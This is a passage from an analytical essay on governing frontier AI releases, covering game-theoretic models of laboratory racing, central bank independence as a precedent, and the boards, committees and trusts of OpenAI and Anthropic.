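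A firm wants an aggressive delegate if aggression makes its rival retreat, and a cautious one if caution makes the rival more cautious. Laboratories could be in either position. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each laboratory gets −1 instead of 1 when both release, because two rushed models are much more dangerous than one. B would then rather hold back and get 0 than release too. A's best delegate is therefore someone known to approve every release, because B will hold back and A will get 4. But if both laboratories appoint such a person, both release and get −1. This is the game of chicken, and it is a reason not to let a laboratory pick who decides on its releases.

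All of these results depend on B knowing what A's delegate has been told to do. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that rivals cannot observe can work as a commitment. In the sales example, B cuts back to 3 units only because it expects A to sell 6. But if B sells 3, A's owners would do best by secretly changing the contract so that the manager sells 4.5, which would earn them 20.25 instead of 18. B can work this out, so it ignores the announced bonus, and both firms go back to selling 4.

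Katz proves this for cases where everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of hiring an agent, and where owner and agent have the same preferences about income and effort. Katz thinks these cases are the exception. In other cases, terms that the owner wrote only to motivate the agent or share risk can also commit the agent, even if rivals never see them. For example, a laboratory might make its safety officers personally liable for accidents only to keep them careful. A rival that assumes any sensible company would do this could then expect those officers to be slow to approve a release.

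In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied contracts that the parties announce in public but can renegotiate in secret. They found that such an announcement can still serve as a commitment, depending on how one agent's action changes the other's best reply and on how the rival's action directly affects the owner. Laboratory A's case looks similar, because A could announce a board with a veto over releases and its managers could later persuade the board's members in private not to use it. B would see the announcement and the later release, but not what happened between them.

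### Tying both laboratories together

In the prisoner's dilemma, A's mistake is to promise to wait whatever B does. A can avoid this by making a commitment that binds it only while B is bound too. If each laboratory promises "I will wait if you wait", they can keep their promises by both waiting or by both releasing, and nobody knows which to expect. It works better for each promise to depend on the other laboratory's commitment rather than on its action, because a commitment can be checked before anyone acts.

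Suppose A's body has irrevocable instructions to wait if B has given its own body the same instructions, and to release otherwise. If B gives those instructions, both wait and B gets 3. If B doesn't, A releases, so B releases too and gets 1. B therefore gives the instructions. A risks nothing by going first, because if B refuses, A gets the 1 it would have had anyway. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites a more general result by Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai from 1991: even in a game played only once, delegates with suitable contracts can reach many outcomes, including cooperative ones, that the players could not reach by themselves.

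B's commitment must be visible to A and hard for B to change in secret. If B could privately tell its body to release after all, B would get 4 and A would get 0. The clause about rivals' releases in OpenAI's 2025 framework was a weaker conditional promise, because rivals could not get OpenAI to wait by agreeing to wait themselves, and OpenAI decided whether the condition had been met.

A regulator covering both laboratories makes the agreement unnecessary if it penalizes early release heavily enough. Releasing early gains a laboratory 1 whether its rival waits (4 instead of 3) or releases (1 instead of 0). An expected penalty above 1 therefore makes waiting the better choice in both cases, and neither laboratory has to trust the other. If the regulator catches only one early release in four, the penalty has to exceed 4. The penalty also has to grow with the prize. If releasing alone were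 worth 10, the expected penalty would have to exceed 7, so a fine that Congress set in dollars years earlier might no longer deter anyone.

A third laboratory, C, could operate in another country, where the regulator has no power. If all three wait, each gets 3, and if all three release, each gets 1. If C releases while A and B wait, C gets 4 and the other two get nothing, so C releases. The penalty still makes A and B wait, so they get 0 each, when they would have had 1 each without the regulator. This is the same position A was in when it bound itself to wait, except that A and B can now complain to the government.

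If the danger from a release falls on whoever releases, C gets only 2 from releasing alone, so it prefers to wait once A and B are certain to wait. C might also be too far behind to take much of the market. If A and B still get 2.5 each by waiting while C releases, their government does better to keep them waiting than to let everyone release, which would leave them with 1 each. The regulator can then hold firm for as long as its country's lead lasts.

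*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) estimates that a regulator in the leading country could impose about a year of delay. The estimate uses figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts that country's lead at four to eight months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also finds that the leader could pause alone for at most 12 months before being overtaken. This only weakly supports the first estimate, because the second model takes a 12-month catch-up time as an input.

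### What one laboratory's restraint would achieve

A laboratory can vary when it releases and how much it spends on safety, so a simple choice between waiting and releasing leaves a lot out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first formal models that allows for this. Each of n teams has some skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety level builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

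If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Here n is the number of teams, e is how much they dislike losing to each other, and μ is how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. With two teams, μ = 1.5 and e = 1, each chooses 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. With five teams, the chance rises to 70 per cent. With two teams and e = 0.5, it falls to zero. A team has more to gain from cutting corners when it has more rivals or dislikes losing more, and less to gain when skill matters more.

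Armstrong and colleagues assume that whoever finishes first gets everything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead treats winning as a matter of chance. It models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to building more capable models. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three.

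A racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. κ (kappa) is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π now stands for the prize's share of everything the laboratories could gain. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each laboratory takes account of only one Nth of the hazard. With three laboratories, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hazard has to fall by about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a rule that slowed all three equally, it would have to fall by only 0.25 per cent a month, because no laboratory would gain ground on another.

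In Gan's main scenario, the racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months with a 6 per cent chance. If one laboratory adopts the slow pace alone, the others slow down somewhat, from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. One laboratory's restraint therefore achieves about 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that the common rule would.

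That is more than the prisoner's dilemma would suggest, but the laboratory that does it loses a lot. It finishes about four years after its rivals. Under Gan's formulas, its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in eighty, and its overall payoff falls by roughly a fifth, even after counting the lower risk of catastrophe. If it slowed only to 10 per cent of its computing power, it would lose very little, but the chance of catastrophe would still be 68 per cent.

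Rivals might also respond to restraint by speeding up. Gan finds that when N laboratories start at equal speeds, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory would be worth without it. With two laboratories that threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. With three, the prize has to be more than 3 times that worth, and with four, more than 8 times. A cautious delegate is therefore more likely to lead rivals to slow down in a market with few competitors.

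Gan chose κ to make the laboratories race at 50 per cent of their computing power, so the model is not evidence that competition is that strong. The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the chance were 25 per cent, a racing laboratory would demand 7 times the hazard reduction that the common rule requires, instead of 33 times. Below about 12 per cent, no value of κ produces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, although those answers do not assume development at full speed.

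In this model, requiring more safety work also speeds up the race. If every laboratory has to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, each further step becomes less dangerous, so the laboratories put 75 per cent into capability. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent, but the same safety effort under a common rule on speed would bring it to 4 per cent. When safety research is more productive, the faster race similarly cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. Extra safety work still helps on balance, though a body that could order it but not order delay would lose part of the benefit. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

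### Does it help to know what the rival is doing?

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes the race in their model more dangerous. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster is 25 per cent when neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. It rises to 50 per cent if each team learns its own skill, and to about 52 per cent if each also learns the other's. A team that learns it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, knows that skimping on safety could decide the race. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know both skill levels than only their own, but knowing neither is safest in every case.

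Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change their development speed at any moment, and each immediately sees what the other does. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at the smaller rate β.

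Under permanent pacing, both firms advance only as fast as safety does. If the risk of disaster from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable but permanent pacing is not. Between that level and (1 − g)α, both are stable, as in the assurance game. Above (1 − g)α, only pacing is stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one example with a risk of 0.9, if the rival never slows, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up and then races again ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced throughout. The loss is small, but because of it the leader won't slow down alone.

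Each firm can keep pacing because it would see the other speed up and could immediately do the same. This has the same effect as a conditional commitment, without a signed agreement. If the firms see each other's models only at release, however, one can gain a lead by speeding up in secret. With g = ½, a firm that secretly goes at full speed for six months builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work, which it keeps after its rival finds out. At moderate levels of risk, pacing then survives only if the cheating is discovered soon enough, although at high levels it survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a laboratory, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. An outsider with no power to refuse anything might therefore still help B to wait by showing B that A is waiting.

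*Racing to Ruin*, by the same two economists, shows that faster discovery that a rival has stopped can backfire. In its model, a firm that stops can never start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, both stopping at once can be stable if discovery is slow, because a firm that waited for proof that its rival had stopped would have to keep taking risks for a long time. If discovery is somewhat faster, waiting for proof adds little risk, so both firms wait and neither stops first. Both stop at once again only when discovery is faster still.

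These results conflict less than they seem to, because the players have different options. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can use news about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. In an extreme case of Gan's model, laboratories immediately publish every finding about capabilities, so none can get ahead and all slow to the pace of the common rule. The model leaves out the fact that Laboratory C could read those findings too. An evaluator who told B how far A had got would probably do more good if B could still change its plans than if both companies were already weeks from release.

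## How does rivalry between laboratories differ from political pressure on central banks?

Central banks don't face competing rivals as AI laboratories do, but they might still be a useful precedent, because governments have delegated interest-rate decisions to them for decades and economists have studied how well this worked. The results are more mixed than commonly described.

### What independence did for inflation

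*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compares 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, from 1950 to 1989. It scores 16 features of each central bank's charter from 0 to 1 and combines the scores into a weighted index. Limits on what the bank may lend to the government carry half the weight, and the appointment, term and dismissal of the bank's chief carry a fifth. Who decides policy and whether the charter puts stable prices first carry 15 percent each.

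West Germany had the highest score for the 1980s, at 0.69, and the United States scored 0.48. Higher scores were associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. Argentina's charter scored 0.40 and Japan's 0.18, yet Argentina had the highest inflation in the sample, while Japan's averaged about 3 per cent.

Argentine law gave the governor of the central bank a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Governors lasted about a year on average. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often governors changed. In developing countries, this count was strongly related to inflation, but the bank's legal independence was not. They suspect that independence suffers when governors change more often than every four or five years, because governors then tend to leave before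 the politicians do. But a governor may also last a long time by being obedient, which they think was probably the case in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and Britain.

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) examined the effects of independence in 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Politically controlled central banks tended to produce higher and more variable inflation, but there was little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Independence seemed to lower inflation without worsening growth or unemployment. This is a better result than Rogoff's theory predicts, since his inflation-averse banker responds too weakly to shocks.

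Low inflation may be only partly due to central bank independence, since countries that dislike inflation may both keep it low and set up independent central banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists this among critics' objections. It also notes that in some of the results, limits on financing the government seem to account for most of the effect. A ban on one kind of transaction is little evidence that officials with a free choice will resist pressure, as those at an AI body would have to.

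### Independence needs someone to defend it

*Declarations Are Not Enough* (Posen, 1995) offers an explanation of why similar central bank laws work in one country and fail in another. Bringing inflation down puts some people out of work, and Posen cites evidence that unemployment rises more, if anything, where the central bank is more independent. The people who lose will press the government to loosen policy, and unless others push back, the government will eventually pressure the bank. A central bank therefore needs a constituency, an organised group that gains from its decisions and will protect it.

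Posen thinks resistance to political pressure on central banks usually comes from the financial sector. Inflation hurts banks. Bankers also give the central bank much of its outside advice and supply some candidates for its top jobs, and governments rely on their opinion when judging its work. This partly answers McCallum's objection that delegation merely moves the motive to break a promise. The motive does move to the government, but the financial sector has a strong interest in resisting it.

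To test the idea, Posen predicted where bankers would be most effective. He expected them to agree more where the same firms both make loans and handle share issues, and to have more influence where the legislature has few parties and the country is federal. He also expected them to support the central bank more where it does not supervise them, since a bank fighting an order about its own lending has less reason to protect the institution that issued the order.

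Posen used these characteristics to build a measure of financial opposition to inflation, and applied it to 17 OECD countries, then to a larger sample that added 15 developing ones. He concludes that both independence and inflation varied with the strength of that opposition. But the samples are small. West Germany, Switzerland and Austria, which had the three highest scores for legal independence in Cukierman and colleagues' index, were all federal states, so it is hard to separate the influence of their bankers from that of everything else they had in common.

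Posen expects that a country which passes an independence law without political support for it may see no lasting fall in inflation. This practical warning is easier to accept than the theory about bankers. He later said "Independence is not insurance" at a Bank of England event, according to Central Banking's *Legal independence 'not 100% insurance', warns Posen*.

### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

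The United States has been testing that warning since August 2025, when President Trump told Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), that he was removing her. Governors serve 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". Trump cited allegations that Cook had committed mortgage fraud before she took office. Cook denies them and says he acted because she "refused to bow to political pressure" on interest rates, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026).

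The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) follows the case through the courts. A district judge blocked Cook's removal in September 2025. An appeals court left the block in place, and so did the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, on 29 June 2026. The majority held that the removal protection is constitutional, that a governor must have notice and a chance to answer the charges, and that courts can keep the governor in office while they review the case.

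The majority did not decide whether Cook's alleged conduct would count as cause. It asked for a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. That leaves a gap in the protection, because a president who dislikes a governor's votes can look for a reason unrelated to policy. A law that allows dismissal only for such reasons still scores 0.83 out of 1 on the dismissal item in Cukierman and colleagues' index.

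The administration also pressured Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed until May 2026. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into cost overruns on the Fed's building renovations. It dropped the case after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's nominee to succeed Powell, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026). Powell has apparently decided to stay on as an ordinary governor, which denies Trump a seat to fill.

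Trump's nominee, Kevin Warsh, has not delivered the interest rate cuts that Trump wanted. At Warsh's first meeting as chair, in June, the Fed voted 12–0 against lowering rates (Kuttner, *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady*, 2026). It raised them in September, and Trump said he did not blame Warsh for the decision but thought he should have voted against it (The Straits Times, *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him*, 2026). In early December the Fed's rate stood between 3.75 and 4 per cent, and most observers expected another rise at the meeting on 8 and 9 December. Trump has called for 1 per cent or lower (NDTV Profit, *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call*, 2026).

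The attempt to remove Cook continues. The Court said in a footnote that Trump could try again if he gave her proper notice and a chance to respond, so in October he set up a committee of inquiry, as PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported. Its three members include his top economic adviser. On 17 November Cook's lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made and said she would not attend, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the closed hearing.

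The protection has held so far, largely because the process is slow. Cook is still a governor more than fifteen months after Trump announced her dismissal. But if one more Supreme Court justice had voted against her, she would probably have been out of office while the case continued. The visible defenders were judges, a senator, Cook and Powell. Bankers may have helped behind the scenes, and the Court's majority did worry that leaving the Fed's status unresolved would "sow doubt" about a leading financial institution. Still, the episode supports Posen's general point more than his claim about finance.

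### The two cases side by side

| | Central bank setting interest rates | Body deciding on AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Who is tempted? | The government | The laboratory, and the government if a rival state is close |
| Can one country or firm succeed alone? | Mostly | Only for some dangers, or while it has a lead |
| Can anyone measure the target? | Yes, every month | Not directly |
| Who holds the information? | The bank, its advisers and the public | Mainly the laboratory |
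| Can the body reverse its errors? | Usually, though the harm may last | A refusal, yes; an approval to publish weights, no |
| How often do decisions recur? | Eight times a year, six from 2028 | Whenever a laboratory finishes a model |
| Can the regulated leave? | With difficulty | Possibly, but slowly |
| Who would defend the body? | Finance, and voters who dislike inflation | Nobody obvious yet |

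A central bank's independence protects its decisions from the government that wrote its charter. An AI body would first need protection from the laboratories it regulates. That is easier in one respect, because a laboratory can lobby and sue but, unlike a government, cannot repeal a statute. However, a laboratory will fight a blocked release harder than any borrower fights a rate rise, because it loses most of a product's sales, while a rate rise costs each of millions of borrowers only a little. If a laboratory in a rival country is close behind, the government is also tempted to allow the release, and the domestic laboratory gains a powerful ally.

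Laboratories depend on each other's restraint in a way that central banks do not. In the 1980s, inflation averaged about 3 per cent in West Germany and about 11 per cent in Italy. West Germany did not need Italian restraint to have stable prices, and Italy gained no obvious advantage over West Germany from its higher inflation. Stable prices also benefit the country that maintains them because, as Cukierman and colleagues point out, its government and businesses can borrow more cheaply. A laboratory that delays a release gets no such benefit from customers who have left for a rival.

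The difference is not absolute. A central bank cannot shield its country from a worldwide rise in energy prices, and the war in Iran has added to American inflation in 2026. An AI body with authority over both laboratory A and laboratory B would remove the competition between them. But West Germany's central bank could succeed at home whatever happened in Italy. An AI body that kept A's and B's models off the market would still have failed if criminals used laboratory C's model to attack the same power grid.

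When the Fed's committee votes for a higher interest rate, the Fed changes its own rate, whereas an AI body has to stop someone else's product. Its refusal works only if the laboratory obeys or a court makes it obey. A licensing regime, under which nobody may release a model without prior approval, strengthens the body's position because officials under pressure then only have to withhold that approval. A refusal that the laboratory obeys also has a more direct effect than a rate rise, which works slowly through the decisions of millions of people.

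### Judging a body that prevents things

An AI body's lack of a measurable target is a serious weakness. Suppose it refuses ten models, each of which would have had a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all ten would have been harmless is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 per cent. The body may have been right to refuse all ten, but the companies will probably also be right that none would have caused a disaster. A central bank that raises rates can point to the next year's inflation figures, although it too has to argue about what would have happened otherwise.

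An AI body could publish in advance the test results that would lead it to refuse a model. Outsiders could then check whether it had followed its own rule, even if they could not tell whether the rule was right. Similarly, in a questionnaire that Cukierman and colleagues sent to specialists, a central bank with a published target for the quantity of money scored higher if it kept to the target, because it could hold to that figure when the government pressed for looser policy. A threshold for AI models would become outdated faster than a money target, since each new generation can do things that the tests' designers did not anticipate.

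An AI release authority, like a central bank, would get much of its information from the industry. Posen describes the financial sector as the main outside source of information and advice for central bankers and elected officials. This dependence risks capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. Bankers generally want low inflation, so their influence pushes a central banker towards the mandate. Posen quotes Lohmann's suggestion that a government might pick an inflation-averse banker by "deliberately allowing the central banker to be captured by the financial community". Capture would push an AI body away from its mandate, because a laboratory with a finished model wants to release it.

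Capture does not always help central banks, because banks dislike sharp rises in interest rates, which can wipe out their profits, and may lobby for easier credit. Laboratories, in turn, might want strict rules for everyone else. Even so, a government can safely let a central banker spend a career among bankers, but it would have to be much more careful about an AI regulator who came from a laboratory.

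### One lapse, and the chance to leave

The Fed cut rates six times between September 2024 and December 2025, then raised them in September 2026. It can correct a mistake at a later meeting, though that won't restore a job someone has already lost. An AI body can also reverse a refusal, though the release will have been delayed somewhat, but it can't undo an approval once a model's weights have been published.

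A laboratory can apply again after each refusal and needs only one approval. If pressure gives it a 5 per cent chance each time, ten applications give it about a 40 per cent chance of at least one approval. But reapplying is also how a laboratory would show that its safeguards had improved, so a limit on applications would sometimes keep a safe model off the market.

Frequent decisions help a central bank build a reputation, because people can compare each one with the last. Kelty reports in *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* that the Fed plans to cut its rate votes to six a year starting in 2028, and that former officials worry about larger moves and less understanding of its aims. A body that judged several laboratories might decide about as often as a central bank. But each model raises somewhat different dangers, so people may learn little from a refusal in March about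 what the body will do in June. Fewer decisions would give politicians fewer occasions to interfere, though each would probably attract more of their attention.

A central bank that is too lax can drive people away from its currency. Where inflation is very high, many save in dollars instead. An AI body faces the opposite risk, because a laboratory might move abroad if the body is too strict. Moving staff, investors and data centres would take much longer than the three months in dispute, and the government could still ban domestic sales of a model trained abroad. The threat to leave may therefore matter more than the move itself, especially to a government already afraid of losing its lead.

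### Who would stand up for an AI body?

Posen's argument suggests looking for an organised group that would lose if the body gave in. Power companies, hospitals and banks could form such a group, because a dangerous model could attack their software and governments listen to them. But these organisations have many other concerns, and some of them will want to buy the model. Laboratory B would support a refusal to laboratory A, but only until its own model came up for review.

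The laboratories as a group might have reason to support an independent authority. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, they all do better if they all wait, much as banks collectively benefit from stable prices. But a rate rise reaches a bank as a change in the whole economy, whereas a refusal to allow a release would be an order to a particular laboratory. Posen expects this kind of conflict to weaken bankers' support for a central bank that supervises them.

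Voters also help central banks, because they notice prices. The Straits Times attributes the Republicans' loss of Congress in November 2026 partly to the cost of energy, food, housing and healthcare, and that loss gives any politician a reason to be careful about inflation. Nobody notices an attack that didn't happen because an AI body blocked a model's release. A serious accident could quickly build public support for such a body, but support based on anger might fade within a few years if nothing else went wrong.

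### What the Fed can lend to AI

Some of the Fed's protections would still be useful. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, suggests adapting them for safety teams inside laboratories. Team members would have protection against removal, the company's board would approve their appointment, and their work would have separate funding that did not depend on the company's growth. The Fed's funding is similarly independent because it comes from interest on government securities, not a budget approved by Congress.

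These protections would work as well for an AI body as for a central bank, since none requires a measurable target or the absence of competitors. They help an official keep a job and a budget after refusing a release, but whether the refusal is worthwhile still depends on what rival laboratories do. Caputo thinks laboratories would still need outside regulation. He also gave the Federal Trade Commission as an example of an independent agency, but the Supreme Court struck down the removal protection of that commission's members on the same day it protected Cook.

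### Is bank supervision a closer match?

Bank supervisors inspect individual banks and can order them to change or stop what they are doing. Their work is much closer to an AI body's than setting interest rates is, because they have to restrain someone else's business, often relying on that business's own records. The bank knows exactly what an order costs it, can hire lawyers to fight it, and has competitors, some under other supervisors. Supervisors also can't point to a count of the failures they prevented, because nobody can make one.

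A bank's losses are measured in money, so a supervisor can require it to hold capital against them, but nobody knows how to express the danger of an AI model in a comparable unit. Banks have also failed often enough for supervisors to learn from the failures.

Banks that accept supervision get deposit insurance from the government and access to emergency loans from the central bank, so a bank that left the system would lose valuable protection. An AI regulator would have little to offer a laboratory except permission to release its model. A government could add other benefits, such as contracts, but these would secure the laboratory's cooperation only if it valued them more than a few months' lead over a rival.

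Supervision is therefore the better guide to an AI body's daily work, though a less encouraging one. If Posen is right, a central bank that supervises banks loses some of its best allies. Columbia Business School's *How to Keep Central Banks Independent* (2019) describes how responsibility for financial stability has also made central bankers' actions more visible and politically sensitive since the 2008 crisis. Some observers recommend going back to a narrow mandate for stable prices, but an AI body would have no such mandate to go back to.

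The Fed's legal protection also owes a lot to its monetary role. In upholding it, the Supreme Court relied on the first two national banks and on what it called the founders' belief that "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference". Supporters of an independent AI regulator would need a different argument.

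## Have the laboratories' own boards, trusts and pledges held against commercial pressure?

OpenAI and Anthropic built some independence into their companies years before Congress considered an AI regulator. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to attract capital, the non-profit's board kept control of it. Few companies have given a board so much legal freedom from investors. The directors had a duty to the mission of benefiting humanity and no duty to increase profits, and they could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors.

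### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he was "not consistently candid" with them. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the next board, concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. It could still hire OpenAI's staff, and within three days it had offered Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, a new research group of their own. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* points out that those employees held valuable equity, and that the dismissal seemed likely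 to ruin a company worth more than $80 billion. Altman returned five days after the vote. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including one who had changed his mind and signed the staff letter.

OpenAI's board lost even though it still had its full legal powers. The company's value lay mostly in its employees, who could leave within days. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave believable, since few other employers could have taken on 700 people at once. If the directors had held out, much the same team would probably have built similar models at Microsoft, where no non-profit board could stop them.

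Even so, WilmerHale found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. The two accounts are compatible, since the directors may have had no objection to releasing any particular model and still have felt unable to oversee a company whose reports they did not trust.

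The directors also asked staff to accept a large loss while explaining very little at the time. A board that blocked one dangerous model and published the test results might keep more of its employees' support, but it would still be asking people with valuable shares and offers from rivals to accept the decision.

### What OpenAI's safety committee may stop

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when it became an independent committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

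In October 2025 OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI accepted certain terms. Under those terms, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. The chair of the foundation's safety and security committee may attend the corporation's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

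The terms also let the committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. But they do not mention halting a training run or stopping the company from using a model internally. The committee does review the safety of model development, so it could perhaps require a safeguard strict enough to stop training. OpenAI's managers could dispute that reading, and in the meantime a model that the committee had kept off the market could still help build the next one.

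The committee is also less separate from the business than its place in the foundation suggests. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board, though the terms required at least one more foundation-only director within a year. The attorneys general are probably the more useful protection, because an attempt to weaken the committee could now bring two state governments into the dispute. The directors of 2023 had nobody outside the company to defend them.

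It's hard to tell whether the committee has ever halted a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025, saying the committee's proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may help managers speak frankly to the committee. But if refusals stay secret, rivals can't know that OpenAI is holding a model back, so the committee's restraint can't persuade them to wait too.

### How Anthropic's trust works

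Over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2023, just after Altman's return to OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, TIME reports. Anthropic had made a Long-Term Benefit Trust responsible for protecting its mission. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which has no claim on profits. The stock is mainly used to elect directors, at first one of five and later a majority, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

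The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They elect new trustees after notifying a committee of the company's board, and serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. In October 2026 the trustees included the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported. Because a trustee's colleagues decide whether the trustee stays, the short term makes trustees depend on one another more than on the chief executive, though it looks weak compared with a Fed governor's fourteen years.

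Suppose Laboratory A had this structure and its managers wanted to release the model that can attack power grids. The trustees could not forbid the release directly. Anthropic's prospectus gives its trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), and they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). The trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them, and those directors would then have to win a vote and order the managers to wait. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it can probably do so only through the directors.

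According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. An ordinary release as a service may not require notice, because the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls or rents.

The trust's majority can also disappear without anyone changing the rules. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. In a dispute that summer, his vote could have decided it against the trust's directors. loops urged the trust to fill the seat.

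### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic's lawyers gave shareholders a way to bypass the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust from the start. According to the lawyers' 2023 account, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required share rises as the trust gains power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic has not publicly demonstrated that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

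The argument for such an override is serious. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) examines the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000, where an independent board kept authority over the social mission. The paper concludes that people with the power to override investors harmed the investors and also achieved the opposite of what the mission required. It says this risk can explain why Anthropic installed a "kill switch". Trustees can be wrong about safety too, and a trust that nobody could remove might block a model that would have protected people.

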